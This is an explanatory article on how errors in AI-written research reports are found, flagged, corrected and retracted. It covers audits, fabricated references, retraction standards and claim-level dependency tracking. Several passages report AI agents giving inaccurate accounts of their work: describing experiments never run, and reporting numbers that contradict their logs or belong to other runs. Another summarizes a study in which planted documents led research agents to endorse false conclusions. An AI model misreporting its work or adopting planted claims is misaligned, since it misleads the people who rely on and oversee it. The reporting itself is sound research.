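# Correcting and retracting errors in AI-generated research

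## How errors in AI-written research spread

Correcting AI-generated research means finding false statements in AI-written documents, warning the people and machines that rely on those documents, and correcting later work based on them. Journals have long corrected human-written research by attaching notices to individual papers. But many AI-written documents never go through a journal, and other AI systems may reuse them before anyone has checked them.

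An AI-written report is a research document whose text, analysis or proofs came mainly from an AI system, whether or not anyone publishes it. A "deep research" assistant, which searches the web over many steps and writes a summary with citations, may produce a literature review that one person reads once. "AI scientist" systems also run experiments or analyse data before they write the paper. Some reports are public, such as mathematical proofs that a model found and a company or a mathematician published.

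A claim is a single statement in a report that can be true or false on its own. A flag is a public warning that a claim or document is in doubt while someone checks it. Journals call this an expression of concern. *Science* issued one in 2026 for a study of chatbots and conspiracy theories, after the researchers found inconsistencies in their data. A correction changes part of a published document and leaves the rest in place. A retraction is a public notice that readers should no longer rely on a document's findings. For reports and preprints (papers posted before peer review), it is usually called a withdrawal. Downstream work is any paper, guideline, report or model output that relies on an earlier claim.

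### Four kinds of error

In November 2026, the publisher Taylor & Francis retracted an editorial citing several works that do not exist, according to Retraction Watch, a news site that covers retractions. The editors of one of the publisher's education journals had written the editorial, and they could not explain how the references had got into it.

A real reference that does not support the claim is harder to notice than a made-up one, because the link works. *OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) describes a model that reported about 91% efficacy for mRNA vaccines against symptomatic COVID-19. The figure was roughly right, but the PubMed number attached to it belonged to an eye study that never mentions a vaccine.

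A wrong calculation or proof step is an error in the report's own work rather than in its sources. For example, OpenAI withdrew three mathematical manuscripts in October 2026 because of a sign error.

The remaining kind of error arises when a report cites a paper in good standing and the journal later retracts it. The claim that relied on the paper loses its support even though the writer made no mistake, and no check at the time of writing could have caught the problem.

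### How often the reports err

The most direct audits check a finished report claim by claim. In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) did this for their own AI scientist, an Edison Scientific system that alternates between data analysis and literature search for up to 12 hours. They drew 102 statements from three of its reports and asked scientists to reproduce each one or find support for it in the literature, without showing them the code or papers behind it. The scientists judged 79.4% of the statements accurate. The rate was 85.5% for statements from data analysis and 82.1% for those from the literature, but only 57.9% for those that interpreted the two together.

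Those percentages imply only 19 statements of interpretation, 11 of them accurate, so the last figure could be off by twenty points in either direction. The company also chose the three reports. An even smaller outside test had similar results. *When AI Does Science*, a 2025 evaluation of Kosmos in radiation biology, checked three hypotheses the system had proposed. Statistical testing supported one, about the gene CDO1. Another fitted the data no better than noise would have.

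Private business reports show a similar rate. *DealsFlow* (2026) describes an AI system that screens start-ups for venture capital investors. Two reviewers rated all 240 cited claims in 20 of its reports and found 84.2% fully supported, but 14 of the reports needed at least one correction. The reviewers made 29 corrections in all: they toned down 12 overstated claims, removed or replaced 8 unsupported ones, added 6 material issues that the reports had left out, and repaired 3 citations. A report with a dozen cited claims can easily contain an error even when the error rate per claim is low.

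Results look far worse when AI agents attempt new science and a single failure is enough to fail the paper. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested nine agents on 15 unpublished follow-ups to existing papers. The follow-ups were proposed by scientists who had written the original papers, most of whom work or worked at US national laboratories, and who also wrote down what a good follow-up must contain. Each agent wrote a paper on each follow-up. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed the integrity check, most often because a paper described work the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted the agent's own records. The best agent, GPT-6-Astra, passed the integrity check on 11 of its 15 papers, while six of the nine agents never passed it.

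The grading method tempers this result, because a paper had to satisfy every integrity criterion to pass and the judge was an AI model, the same GPT-6-Astra that came first. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) counted 469 failures among 2,376 judgments on individual criteria, about one in five. When they had a model from another company regrade 30 of the papers, it passed twice as many as GPT-6-Astra had.

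Alfaqeeh and colleagues also examined what the failures consisted of. The judge almost never recorded overt cheating, such as results typed directly into the code. Far more often, the paper described the work inaccurately. One agent, for example, wrote that it had trained a model for 400 rounds when its logs showed 320. Human annotators then labelled 256 numbers from 18 of the papers. Of the 53 that lacked proper support, 47 were real values from the wrong experiment, metric or run, and only 6 appeared nowhere in the agent's files. After weighting for how they had drawn the sample, the researchers estimated that about four in five unsupported numbers were misplaced in this way. One agent reported the baseline's score as that of its new method. Another reported a timing of 1.57 seconds as a measure of how much larger its quantum circuit had become. Such numbers are harder to catch than invented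 ones because a reader who searches the files will find them.

For *ScientistCrew* (Nguyen and Bagci, 2026), two people audited five finished AI-written papers on small studies by hand and found the numbers almost always right. The remaining problem was overreach. The papers made claims about a wider class of methods than they had tested, such as "linear classifiers" when the experiment covered only logistic regression. Overreach is similar to citing a reference that does not support the claim, because in both cases the evidence is real but the sentence goes beyond it. Overreach was also what the *DealsFlow* reviewers corrected most often.

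The rate of invented references depends heavily on the system. Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *ScientistOne*, audited 75 papers from five AI scientist systems and found that up to 21% of one system's references did not exist. When they reran the code, one system's reported scores could be reproduced in only 42% of papers. Their own system had no invented references among 337. These results come from developers comparing their system with its rivals, but others can at least easily check whether a reference exists.

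The rate of invented web links also varies between systems. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) counted a link as invented if it was dead and the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy of it. By that test, 3% to 13% of links were invented across ten systems, most of them from 2025 or earlier. The rate was 10.7% for the two deep research agents together and 4.8% for models that do a single search. Google's agent accounts for nearly all of that gap, with 13.3% of its links invented, compared with 3.5% for OpenAI's.

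Agents that work through proper databases rarely invent references. They more often cite real papers that do not support their claims. Of 4,863 citations that Jeong collected from biomedical agents, 0.7% did not lead to a paper. An AI judge estimated that 15.9% of the rest led to a paper that did not support the claim. A judge from a different model family put the figure at 10.6%, and medical experts have not yet checked either estimate. In mathematical writing, invented references are the more common error, and Jeong cites a study in which almost 54% of references were fabricated.

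Human judges are not fully reliable either. *DeepFact* (2026) reports that specialists with doctorates, checking claims in deep research reports on their own subjects, were right on only 60.8% of hidden test claims. Any audit of complex claims, including the audits cited above, will contain some errors. Figures based on a mechanical test, such as whether a reference exists or a number matches the log, deserve more trust than figures based on judgment.

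### Invented references in the medical literature

The largest count of fabricated references so far covers published medical papers, most of which list human authors. A team led by Maxim Topaz at Columbia University searched nearly 2.5 million papers for references to works that do not exist. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that about one paper in 277 from the first seven weeks of 2026 contained at least one such reference, up from one in 458 in 2025 and one in 2,828 in 2023.

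The team worked from the open-access papers in PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical articles. Software looked up each reference's identifier and compared the record it found with the details in the citing paper. When the two disagreed, the software filtered out likely false alarms and searched for the remaining works in four databases, including Google Scholar. The team counted a work as invented if it was missing from all four, and treated a real work with the wrong identifier as an ordinary mistake. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) reports 4,046 invented references in 2,810 papers, out of 97.1 million references that the team could verify. The method's precision was 91%, so about one in eleven of the references it flagged was a false alarm. Topaz nonetheless considers the totals underestimates.

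The sharp rise began in mid-2024, about when papers written with the help of language models would have started to appear, but the team also names paper mills (businesses that sell manuscripts) and changes in journal indexing as possible causes, so these figures don't measure the error rate of AI-written reports. At the time of the audit, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers, according to Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026). *Analyses find thousands of scientific papers with AI-generated errors* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) adds that publishers had corrected or retracted the other 1.6% for unrelated reasons, without fixing the references. The affected papers include 28 clinical trial studies and 79 systematic reviews, which pool the evidence on a question and often inform medical guidelines.

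### The routes one false claim takes

Errors spread most directly through readers who remember and repeat them. Someone reads a false claim in a report, believes it and repeats it in a meeting a month later, with no link back to the report. A publisher can post a notice on the report's page, but it reaches only readers who return to the page or hear about the notice elsewhere. A private report has no such page, and only the person who asked for it knows who else has a copy.

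Topaz says that other papers already cite some of the invented references, and that some appear in systematic reviews that inform clinical care. A publisher can find most citing papers through citation databases and write to their authors, but it cannot change what another journal has printed.

Search indexes hold copies or descriptions of documents and serve them to people and, increasingly, to AI systems. Looking up documents while answering a question is called retrieval, and it led chatbots to describe the fictitious disease "bixonimania" as real. A publisher has some influence over what is retrieved if it sends out status metadata (machine-readable information on whether a document is current, corrected or withdrawn) and the index passes it on. Chauhan (2026) points out in *Dead Science Walking* that an AI system cannot give less weight to a retracted paper if the text it is given doesn't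 mention the retraction. Even when an index passes on the metadata, copies on other websites remain unchanged.

Once a false claim is indexed, it can pass into another agent's report. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how easily this happens in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*. They wrote a false conclusion for each of 100 research questions and generated documents that argued for it in the style of papers, news stories, blogs or posts. They then added the documents to the material that deep research agents could find. No report adopted the false conclusion when no document was planted, but 54.7% did on average when there was one, counting only reports that endorsed the conclusion as their own. The document's rank in the search results made almost no difference, and planting more documents added little.

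Zhu and colleagues designed these documents to persuade, so an honest mistake in an ordinary report may well spread less. Still, ignorance does not easily explain the agents' failure. Five AI models with web search had each examined every planted document on its own and classified it as misleading, and three of those models also ran the open-source agents in the experiment.

Claims also change within a single system, because most deep research products are teams of agents that pass notes to one another. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) compared what each agent wrote with what it had received. In Nvidia's AI-Q, the component that copied passages from one web page at a time made mistakes in 3.8% of cases, while the agent that turned such material into research notes made them in 70.8% of its sentences. Many of the mistakes in the notes were lost or incomplete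 citations rather than falsehoods, but without a citation, later readers and agents cannot trace a claim to its source if the source is discredited. A publisher can warn later agents through the index, but it cannot recall a report that an agent has already delivered to a private user.

The last route is through training data, the text a model learns from before its release. A trained model has no record of which document taught it which claim, and a later notice does not change the model. The publisher can at best hope that developers drop or label the document before they train the next model. Chauhan argues that this route can become a loop, in which AI systems write papers, the papers enter the literature, and new systems learn from them. Chauhan estimates that a pipeline of retrieval, writing and automated review could amplify existing distortions in the literature about 2.18 times in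 a single pass. Chauhan reached that figure by multiplying three factors, which were set by judgement from related research. Nobody has yet measured such a loop in a working AI scientist.

People can try to stop or repair these errors in four ways. They can withdraw the whole report and post a public notice that nobody should rely on it, correct the false claim and every claim that depends on it, or check reports before release. They can also mark errors in the data that AI systems read, so that a system that looks up a document or trains on it also receives the document's status.

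## Withdrawing the whole report with a public notice

A journal article has an identifier, a current status and a publisher responsible for it. The identifier is usually a DOI, a permanent code that leads to the document even if its web address changes. If AI-written reports had all three, a reader could learn with one look-up whether a report had been retracted. If it had, the reader would not need to work out which of its claims were still valid.

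People are bad at working out which claims in a report are wrong. Even the specialists who checked claims for *DeepFact* were often wrong, and misplaced numbers like those that Alfaqeeh and colleagues found are easy to miss. One bad reference also casts doubt on the rest of the report, because a system that never opened one of its sources may not have opened the others. Checking them all could take a reader more time than the report saved.

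Journals have tried partial retractions, which withdrew some of an article's findings and left the rest in force. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises editors and publishers, gave up on the practice because readers struggled to tell such an article's status and which parts they could rely on. The National Information Standards Organization (NISO), an American body whose recommendations are voluntary, also recommends against it in *Communication of Retractions, Removals, and Expressions of Concern (CREC)* (2024).

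### From complaint to notice

A retraction can begin with a reader's complaint, an author's own admission or a publisher's investigation. Under COPE's *Retraction guidelines* (2025), the journal's editor makes the decision unless the editor is compromised or has a conflict of interest, though the publisher may help investigate, recommend an outcome and sign the notice jointly. Retraction is warranted when the flaws are so serious that readers cannot rely on the findings, whether honest error or misconduct caused them.

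The 2025 version of COPE's guidelines also recommends retraction when authors have hidden the involvement of AI, when nobody can verify who wrote a paper, or when there are serious concerns about who is accountable for the research, according to Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*. A report that declares its AI authorship would avoid the first of these grounds, but it could still face retraction over accountability if no person or company takes responsibility for it.

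An editor convinced that a paper is unreliable should publish the retraction notice as soon as possible, without waiting for uncooperative authors or for a university to finish its inquiry. If a credible concern will take several months to settle, COPE recommends that the journal publish an expression of concern in the meantime. Readers are more likely to miss this than a retraction because, as NISO notes, publishers generally don't change the article's title or watermark the PDF, so a saved copy may show no sign of the concern.

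Under the 2019 version of COPE's guidelines, the notice should identify the article, state who is retracting it and why, and use factual, non-inflammatory language. It should be free to read and easy to distinguish from an ordinary correction. Under the 2025 version, editors should mention relevant outside investigations and may name the reader who raised the problem if that person agrees. Notices often fall short of these standards, and COPE's chair, Nancy Chescheir, told Retraction Watch that some state only that the paper has been retracted.

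The publisher then changes the article itself. NISO asks it to put "RETRACTED:" before the title, including the colon, so that readers don't confuse a retracted paper with one whose title happens to start with the word "Retracted". The publisher should also watermark the PDF, print the retraction date on the first page and in a running header, and link the article and the notice to each other.

The text normally stays online, because someone who follows an old citation needs to learn that the work was retracted and may need to see what the citing paper took from it. NISO reserves full removal for rare cases, such as a court order, a risk to privacy or public health, or a missing licence. Even then, the title, the authors' names and the rest of the record remain.

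### Retraction with replacement

Sometimes an honest mistake changes a paper's results even though the underlying research is sound. *La retractación de artículos científicos*, a Spanish-language article on retraction in health research, gives misclassification and miscalculation as examples. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors' rules allow a journal to retract such a paper and publish a corrected version in its place. The new version goes through editorial and scientific review again and comes with an explanation of the error and the changes.

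The faulty version still goes through the full retraction process, including the watermark and the altered title. The replacement receives a new DOI or a new version of the old one, and NISO wants search tools to rank it above the original. Readers who look up the paper therefore find a replacement in good standing and an original clearly marked as retracted, which avoids the confusion of a partial retraction.

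One advantage of withdrawing and replacing an AI-written report is that a system can produce a new version within hours. Reviewing it takes longer. A second run of the same system may fix the known error but introduce others, so the whole replacement needs as much checking as a new report.

### How the notice travels

Few people visit an article's page just to check whether it has been retracted, so the notice has to appear where they search. The publisher sends an updated record linking the article to the notice to Crossref, the main agency that registers DOIs for scholarly work. The publisher should also alert the databases and archives that took the original. They should mark the article as retracted, add the notice as a separate item and link the two. PubMed, the US government's index of biomedical papers, lets users filter searches for retracted publications.

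Another route is the Retraction Watch Database, which *How Ten Publishers Retract Research* (2026) describes as the most comprehensive public catalogue of retraction notices. Salami, McCumber and Schneider (2024) note that Crossref acquired it in 2023 and opened the data under a licence that lets anyone reuse them. According to Retraction Watch (2025), the database held more than 58,000 retractions by April 2025, and readers can report any that are missing.

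The warning can pass from the databases into reference managers, the software that researchers use to store references and format bibliographies. NISO asks websites to include "RETRACTED:" in the title of any citation that a user downloads. But a reference saved before the retraction stays unchanged unless the software looks it up again.

Some tools check whether cited papers have been retracted. Inera's *Introducing enhanced retraction detection, including matching against the Retraction Watch database* describes how its Edifix program compares each reference in a manuscript with PubMed, Crossref and the Retraction Watch Database. If the DOI or PubMed number matches a retracted paper, the program shows a warning with the date and reason for the retraction. Inera uses all three sources because each may hold information that the others lack.

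### Where the notice gets lost

Databases often disagree about which papers have been retracted. Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the agreement in retraction indexing across 4 multidisciplinary sources*, combined the retraction lists of Crossref, the Retraction Watch Database, and two commercial indexes, Scopus and Web of Science. Only 1,593 (3%) of the 49,924 publications on the combined list were marked as retracted in all four sources.

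That figure overstates the problem. The four sources cover different sets of publications, and a database cannot mark a paper it does not hold. Some entries were also not retracted papers. When the researchers examined 201 of them by hand, 115 were retracted publications and 59 were retraction notices. A fairer measure is the share of publications that at least one source marked as retracted and another held without a mark. There were 10,512 of these, or 21%. Scopus did worst, leaving 32% of the listed items it covered unmarked, compared with 7% for Crossref and 4% for Web of Science.

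Later studies had similar results. *Analyzing the Consistency of Retraction Indexing* extended the comparison to 11 databases and 85,392 items, and still found low agreement when counting only the items each database covered. *Identification of retracted publications and completeness of retraction notices in public health* began with 441 papers already known to be retracted, so stray notices cannot explain its result. The researchers looked the papers up in 11 places and retrieved 2,841 records. Fewer than half of the records showed the retraction, and under 5% of the papers carried a warning everywhere.

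Retraction marks can also disappear. Schneider's group has published a list of items that Crossref marked as retracted in April 2023 but not in July 2024, though some of the original marks may have been mistakes.

Publishers cause part of this disorder. Some have given the notice and the article the same DOI, and some have deleted an article's record when they should have updated it. NISO wrote its recommendation to end these practices, and the numbers may have improved since it came out, a year after Schneider and colleagues collected their data. But NISO cannot enforce it. Until databases agree, a researcher may keep citing a retracted paper because their copy isn't marked as retracted, and a chatbot that reads the same copy gets no warning either.

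### An editorial with invented references

The *Journal of Further and Higher Education* case shows how quickly the procedure can work when a case is fairly simple. In *The examined institution*, an editorial published on 3 May 2026, Christou, Raby and Lambert (2026) argued that threats to academic freedom fall hardest on research about marginalised communities. All three were editors of the journal.

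On 8 September, Retraction Watch reported in *Editors of higher education journal coauthor editorial with fake references* that at least nine of the editorial's 31 references were wrong. Some of the works did not exist. One reference named John Skrentny, a professor in San Diego, as the author of an article in a journal to which he had never submitted anything. Another listed the wrong authors for a real article by Melanie Baak and colleagues. The editorial's text also paraphrased Baak's article but credited a nonexistent paper by someone else.

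Nobody has established how the fake references got into the editorial. Invented references are a common sign of AI use, but the publisher, Taylor & Francis, did not need to prove that AI was used. It asked the authors for details that would let it verify the references, and their answers did not resolve the concerns. It retracted the editorial on 12 November, according to Retraction Watch's *Publisher retracts editorial by education journal’s editors for fake references* (2026). The publisher's integrity team handled the investigation, which fits COPE's exception for conflicts of interest, because the editors would otherwise have been judging their own work.

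The retraction came just over six months after publication and nine weeks after the errors became public. Correcting the reference list alone would not have been enough, because someone would also have had to find the source of each misattributed passage, and the authors' answers had not resolved the concerns. Retraction spared readers from having to trace those passages, but it also withdrew an opinion piece whose main argument may not have depended on the faulty references.

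Another copy could still appear without the notice. The University of Chester, where one of the authors works, created a repository record for the accepted manuscript, which is under embargo until 3 November 2027. If the university does not update the record, it could release the full text without a warning almost a year after the retraction. NISO advises publishers to consider telling repositories about a retraction and suggests that authors do the same for copies they have posted elsewhere, but a publisher may not know these copies exist.

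### The millipede preprint that came back

In June 2023, a review of African millipedes appeared on the preprint server Preprints.org. Henrik Enghoff, a millipede researcher in Copenhagen, was notified by automatic email that the review had cited his work. He found that some of the papers it credited to him did not exist. Staff at the server took the preprint down and barred its authors. The corresponding author later admitted to a Danish newspaper that he had used ChatGPT to produce the manuscript.

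On 25 August, he posted a revised version on another server, Research Square. According to Retraction Watch's *Withdrawn AI-written preprint on millipedes resurfaces, causing alarm*, the new version no longer cited the invented papers attributed to Enghoff or listed the co-authors. Leif Moritz, another specialist, said most of the remaining references were still fictitious. He worried that many of them made millipedes look more harmful to crops than they are, which could mislead policymakers.

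Research Square's feature for spotting retracted work was under repair, and staff were trying to catch such cases by hand. The server's page also listed the manuscript as under review at a journal of tropical insect science. That line disappeared the day after Retraction Watch asked about it. An editor at the journal said he and his colleagues knew of the problems.

The withdrawal applied only to the first posting of the manuscript, and the second was a new document with no record of it. Even a working alert would have had to match the two, and the author had already changed the text and the author list. AI makes this kind of evasion easy, because a chatbot can reword a whole paper in minutes. Both times, the problem came to light because an automatic citation alert reached a scientist who knew his own publications. An invented reference that names no living researcher would not trigger such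 an alert.

Preprints.org also took the paper down, whereas NISO recommends keeping a retracted text visible under a warning. A visible notice would have let anyone who searched for the title or the author learn the paper's history, though it would not have stopped the author from posting the paper again.

### Slow, shaming and blunt

Retraction is slow. The journal *Bioengineered* began investigating a suspicious rise in submissions in 2021. In 2025 its publisher put "under investigation" notices on more than 1,000 articles, and Retraction Watch's *Bioengineered retracts 119 more papers as investigation continues* shows that the investigation was still unfinished. *The Challenges of Scientific Publishing*, an editor-in-chief's account, cites a study of more than 17,000 publications that readers had reported on PubPeer, a site for comments on published papers. Journals had corrected only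 21.5% of them. Not every complaint on PubPeer is justified, but it is hard to believe that four in five are baseless.

Delays can also be hard to measure. In May 2026, the British Educational Research Association announced the retraction of 19 articles, nine months after the schoolteacher and researcher Stephen Vainker had publicly complained of "AI slop" in its journals. Times Higher Education's *Retractions ‘must be the start of AI slop clean-up’, says critic* (2026) reports that the association denied any connection, saying it had uncovered manipulated peer review independently. The association also said Vainker's method, which looks for stock phrases that became common after ChatGPT, was unsound. If it did uncover the manipulation independently, the nine months do not measure how long it took to act after finding it.

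To reduce delays, COPE advises flagging problems early and not waiting for universities. It sets no deadline for retraction because cases differ too much. Andrew Grey, a researcher in Auckland whose investigations have led to many retractions, considers this too vague and wants the notice published within a few weeks of the decision. Grey's position is stronger, at least on this last step, because publishing a notice after the decision should not take months, even though investigations vary in length.

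Publishers can also save time by retracting in batches. When one event affects more than three articles, NISO allows a single notice whose title gives the number of articles and the shared reason. A single notice would also suit an AI system that makes the same mistake in hundreds of reports. COPE says authors affected by someone else's fraud should have the chance of a fresh review before the notice appears.

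The shame is harder to remove, because most people associate retraction with misconduct. An author who expects disgrace has a reason to keep quiet about an error. COPE states that retraction is meant to correct the literature, not to punish anyone, so it calls for neutral wording. Matsubara (2025), in *A Personal Note on “Retraction Notes”*, goes further and asks journals to say in the notice's title when authors requested the retraction themselves. Readers could then tell honest error from misconduct without opening the notice.

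Even a neutrally worded notice can lead to public shame for the author. In 2026 the *Journal of Medical Ethics* retracted a paper with nonexistent references. According to the notice, the author had used generative AI to find and understand sources and had not verified them. Retraction Watch mentioned in its headline that the author was a high school student. Shame may matter less when a company releases a report written by an AI system, since no individual's career depends on the notice, but the company still has a commercial reason to avoid one.

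A more basic difficulty is that many AI-written reports have no DOI, editor or publisher. NISO acknowledges a similar gap for journals that have shut down and left no one in charge, where there may be no way to issue a notice. Many AI-written reports are in that position from the start. A developer can issue notices for the reports it publishes, but not for private ones. In October 2026, OpenAI withdrew its three mathematical manuscripts within a day of posting them. It did this in a public code repository, with no journal involved, and each manuscript now carries a notice that explains the error.

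Retraction also withdraws a report's true claims along with its false ones. Withdrawing every report with an error would have removed most of the reports in the *DealsFlow* audit over a small share of their claims. COPE reserves retraction for work whose findings readers cannot rely on. OpenAI withdrew three of its manuscripts because of errors, but revised 14 others and left them in place. The text of a retracted report stays readable, so a careful reader can trace a true claim to its original source and cite that instead. This works for a literature review, whose claims rest on other documents, but it helps little with a new proof or experiment, because then the report is the original source.

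## Correcting single claims and everything that depends on them

The longer a report is, the more good information a retraction discards. Suppose an AI system gets 99% of its claims right and its mistakes are independent. A report of 20 claims would have an 18% chance of containing at least one error, and a report of 200 claims an 87% chance, even though about 198 of its claims would be sound. Real mistakes cluster, so fewer reports would contain one than this calculation suggests. But the audits of Kosmos and *DealsFlow* found far more than one bad claim in a hundred.

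Retracting a whole report can also hide which claim was wrong. A policy analyst who used one figure from the report may not be able to tell from the notice whether that figure is wrong. The analyst can check it again, which takes time, or delete it, which may remove a true statement from the analyst's own document. If the notice identifies the false claim, people who used other claims can keep them.

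Smaller corrections may also be easier to obtain, because a company has less reason to argue or keep quiet about a mistake when it would lose only a sentence and not the whole report. Journals already correct papers without retracting them, but they attach the correction to the article as a whole. The notice describes the change in prose, and nobody records which other statements, in that article or elsewhere, relied on the changed sentence.

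### What to record about each claim

To correct claims one by one, a publisher needs to give each claim an identifier that stays the same when the text around it moves, as a DOI does for an article. Each claim also needs a link to its source, which may be a passage in a paper, a data file or a step in a calculation. A version history keeps earlier wordings with their dates, so that someone who quoted the claim in March can see how it read then. Finally, the record should list the claim's dependencies, which are the other claims it relies on, because an error in any of them puts the claim in doubt.

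Groth, Gibson and Velterop proposed a format for such records in *The anatomy of a nanopublication* (2010). A nanopublication holds a single claim in a form computers can read, typically a subject, a relation and an object, such as "this gene raises the risk of that disease". It also records where the claim came from, who published the nanopublication and when.

Most nanopublications cannot change after publication. Their web addresses contain a hash, a short code computed from the content, using a method Kuhn and Dumontier described in *Trusty URIs* (2014). Changing even one character produces a different code, so nobody can alter a claim unnoticed under the same address. An author corrects a claim by publishing a new nanopublication that declares the old one superseded, and retracts a claim by publishing a declaration that it is retracted. The old version stays available for anyone following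 an old citation, but it looks the same as before, so software has to search for later declarations to determine whether it is out of date.

The format suits databases, and most nanopublications have come from databases in the life sciences. Research prose is harder to reduce to a subject, a relation and an object. *Broadening the Scope of Nanopublications* (Kuhn, Barbano and colleagues, 2013) therefore allowed claims written as English sentences, provided each made a single point, could stand alone and was a complete statement. Each sentence also had to be "absolute", with words such as "probably" left out and the uncertainty recorded separately. This makes it easier to match sentences that make the same claim. Separating the uncertainty is risky for AI-written reports, because claiming too much is already one of their most common faults, and a system that copies the sentence without its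 uncertainty will overstate the evidence.

### Names for larger and smaller changes

Journals have few labels for a change to a published paper, and both "correction" and "retraction" can sound like a judgment of the author. In *Amending Published Articles*, Barbour, Bloom and colleagues (2017) suggested calling every change an "amendment" and grading it as minor, major or complete. A complete amendment would replace a retraction. All three grades would follow the same procedure, and none would imply that anyone had behaved badly.

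Fanelli, Ioannidis and Goodman (2018), in *Improving the integrity of published science*, proposed more labels so that readers could tell what kind of change had occurred and why. Fanelli had already argued in *Nature* for a category of "self-retraction", which would give credit to scientists who report their own honest mistakes. Using a single neutral word instead protects an author who made an honest mistake, but it also protects one who invented data, and readers have good reason to treat the rest of the second author's work differently.

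With an AI-written report, knowing the size of a change is usually more useful than knowing who was at fault. Readers also need to know whether a claim is false or has only lost its support, and the grades of minor, major and complete do not convey this. *BlueprintRepair* (2026) describes a tool for repairing mathematical proofs that makes this distinction. It stores a proof as a network of smaller theorems, each with its own status. One status means that the computer has refuted the statement, so the AI system repairing the proof should drop or replace it. Another means only that the search for a proof ran out of budget, so the system can split the statement into easier parts or try to prove it directly. A third marks a proof that the system has postponed.

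### How a truth maintenance system works

Once a publisher has recorded the dependencies, a computer can work out what a correction affects. Jon Doyle's *A Truth Maintenance System* (1979) describes a method for this, using a program that tracks which statements another program currently accepts and on what grounds.

Each statement has a list of justifications, each a set of other statements that together are enough to support it. Doyle labels a statement "in" if at least one of its justifications holds and "out" if none do. A statement that is out may still be true, but the system currently has no grounds for accepting it.

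In simplified form, a statement is "in" if every member of at least one of its justifications is also in. The program starts with statements that need no further support, such as findings taken directly from sources in good standing. It then adds every statement that has a complete justification among those already included, and repeats this until no more statements qualify.

When a source fails, the program can update the set of statements without rebuilding all of it. It suspends every statement whose current support depends on the failed source, directly or through other statements. It then restores any suspended statement that has a complete justification among the statements still accepted. Each restored statement may support others, so the program repeats this check until it can restore no more. It no longer accepts the statements that remain suspended.

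The program suspends all the affected statements at the start to prevent circular support. For example, two AI-written reports might cite each other for a figure that one of them took from a paper that has since been retracted. If the program checked the reports one at a time, it would keep the figure in each because the other still supported it. When it suspends the figure in both, neither report has outside support for it, so the program withdraws it from both.

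Doyle also allowed a justification to require that some other statement be out. A report could use this to accept a trial's result on the condition that no retraction notice exists. When someone records a notice, the result automatically goes out. If two accepted statements contradict each other, the program traces them back to the assumptions they depend on and withdraws one of those assumptions. A reader who found two incompatible figures in a report could trace them the same way to get a short list of assumptions that might be wrong.

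### Eight claims about a water filter

In an invented example, a report on whether a rural district should buy clay water filters contains eight claims. The journal that published Trial A, which the report cites, retracts the trial.

| | Claim | Rests on | After the retraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The filter removes 99% of bacteria from well water | A laboratory test | Stands |
| 2 | Households with the filter had 30% fewer cases of diarrhoea | Trial A | Withdrawn |
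| 3 | A filter costs $40 and lasts two years | A price list | Stands |
| 4 | The district has 10,000 households on untreated wells, with about one case each per year | A health survey | Stands |
| 5 | Filters for all of these households would prevent 3,000 cases a year | Claims 2 and 4 together | Withdrawn |
| 6 | Each case prevented would cost about $67 | Claims 3, 4 and 5 together | Withdrawn |
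| 7 | The filter reduces illness | Claim 2 alone, or claim 8 alone | Stands |
| 8 | In another country, households with the filter had 15% fewer cases | Trial B | Stands |

Claim 2 has no source other than Trial A, so the program withdraws it. Claims 5 and 7 currently rest on claim 2, and claim 6 rests on claim 5, so the program suspends all three and then checks whether any has another justification. It restores claim 7 because Trial B also found that the filter reduces illness. It withdraws claim 5, which depends on the 30% figure and has no other justification, and claim 6, which depends on claim 5. The other five claims stand.

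The program can report only that the two dependent claims have lost their support, but a person can recalculate them from the remaining evidence. With Trial B's figure of 15%, the filters would prevent 1,500 cases a year at about $133 each. These are new claims with new justifications, and someone has to judge whether a result from another country applies to this district.

The program can also keep a claim that it should drop. If Trial B had reused some of Trial A's patients, the two trials would not be independent, and claim 7 would depend on the same bad data as claim 2. The program would catch this only if somebody had recorded the overlap. Even without an overlap, readers should be less confident in claim 7, because one trial now supports it instead of two. Doyle's labels can't show this loss of confidence, because they mark each statement only as in or out.

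The same procedure works across documents. A later report might cite this one for Claim 2, or a meta-analysis might have pooled Trial A with other studies. Their authors would need to have recorded the link, and someone would have to tell them that the claim had been withdrawn.

### How OpenAI corrected its 722 manuscripts

In a real case on a larger scale, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems to a public repository on GitHub, a website for sharing code, on 6 October 2026. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three of them the next day.

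The mistake was a wrong sign in "Algebraicity of Weil classes on split abelian eightfolds", a manuscript about a case of the Hodge conjecture in geometry. It invalidated an argument and, with it, a construction that two other manuscripts had reused. One was about Kuga-Satake correspondences and the other about the Hodge conjecture for products of K3 surfaces, according to the French news site Actu Alt Plus (*OpenAI retire 3 manuscrits de maths produits par IA*, 2026). OpenAI withdrew all three manuscripts. Doyle's procedure would also have withdrawn two claims whose only justification had failed.

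OpenAI withdrew the proofs, but the theorems may still be true. A wrong sign can invalidate one proof of a theorem, and someone may find another. The notices on the withdrawn manuscripts explain what OpenAI calls "the gap", so a mathematician who wants to try again can start from where the argument failed.

For the 14 manuscripts that OpenAI revised and kept, Retraction Watch lists repaired proofs, corrected statements, clearer hypotheses and dependencies, and one out-of-date citation. Readers who relied on a theorem can ignore a repair to its proof if the theorem is unchanged, but they need to know about a corrected statement, because the result they used may no longer be the one that OpenAI proved. The grades that Barbour and colleagues proposed would help readers tell these kinds of changes apart.

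The company announced the changes in a public history file in the same repository. GitHub keeps earlier versions of files, so a reader can normally recover the original manuscript and compare it with the revised one. Most journals make this harder, because a reader of a corrected article often sees only the new text and a short description of what changed.

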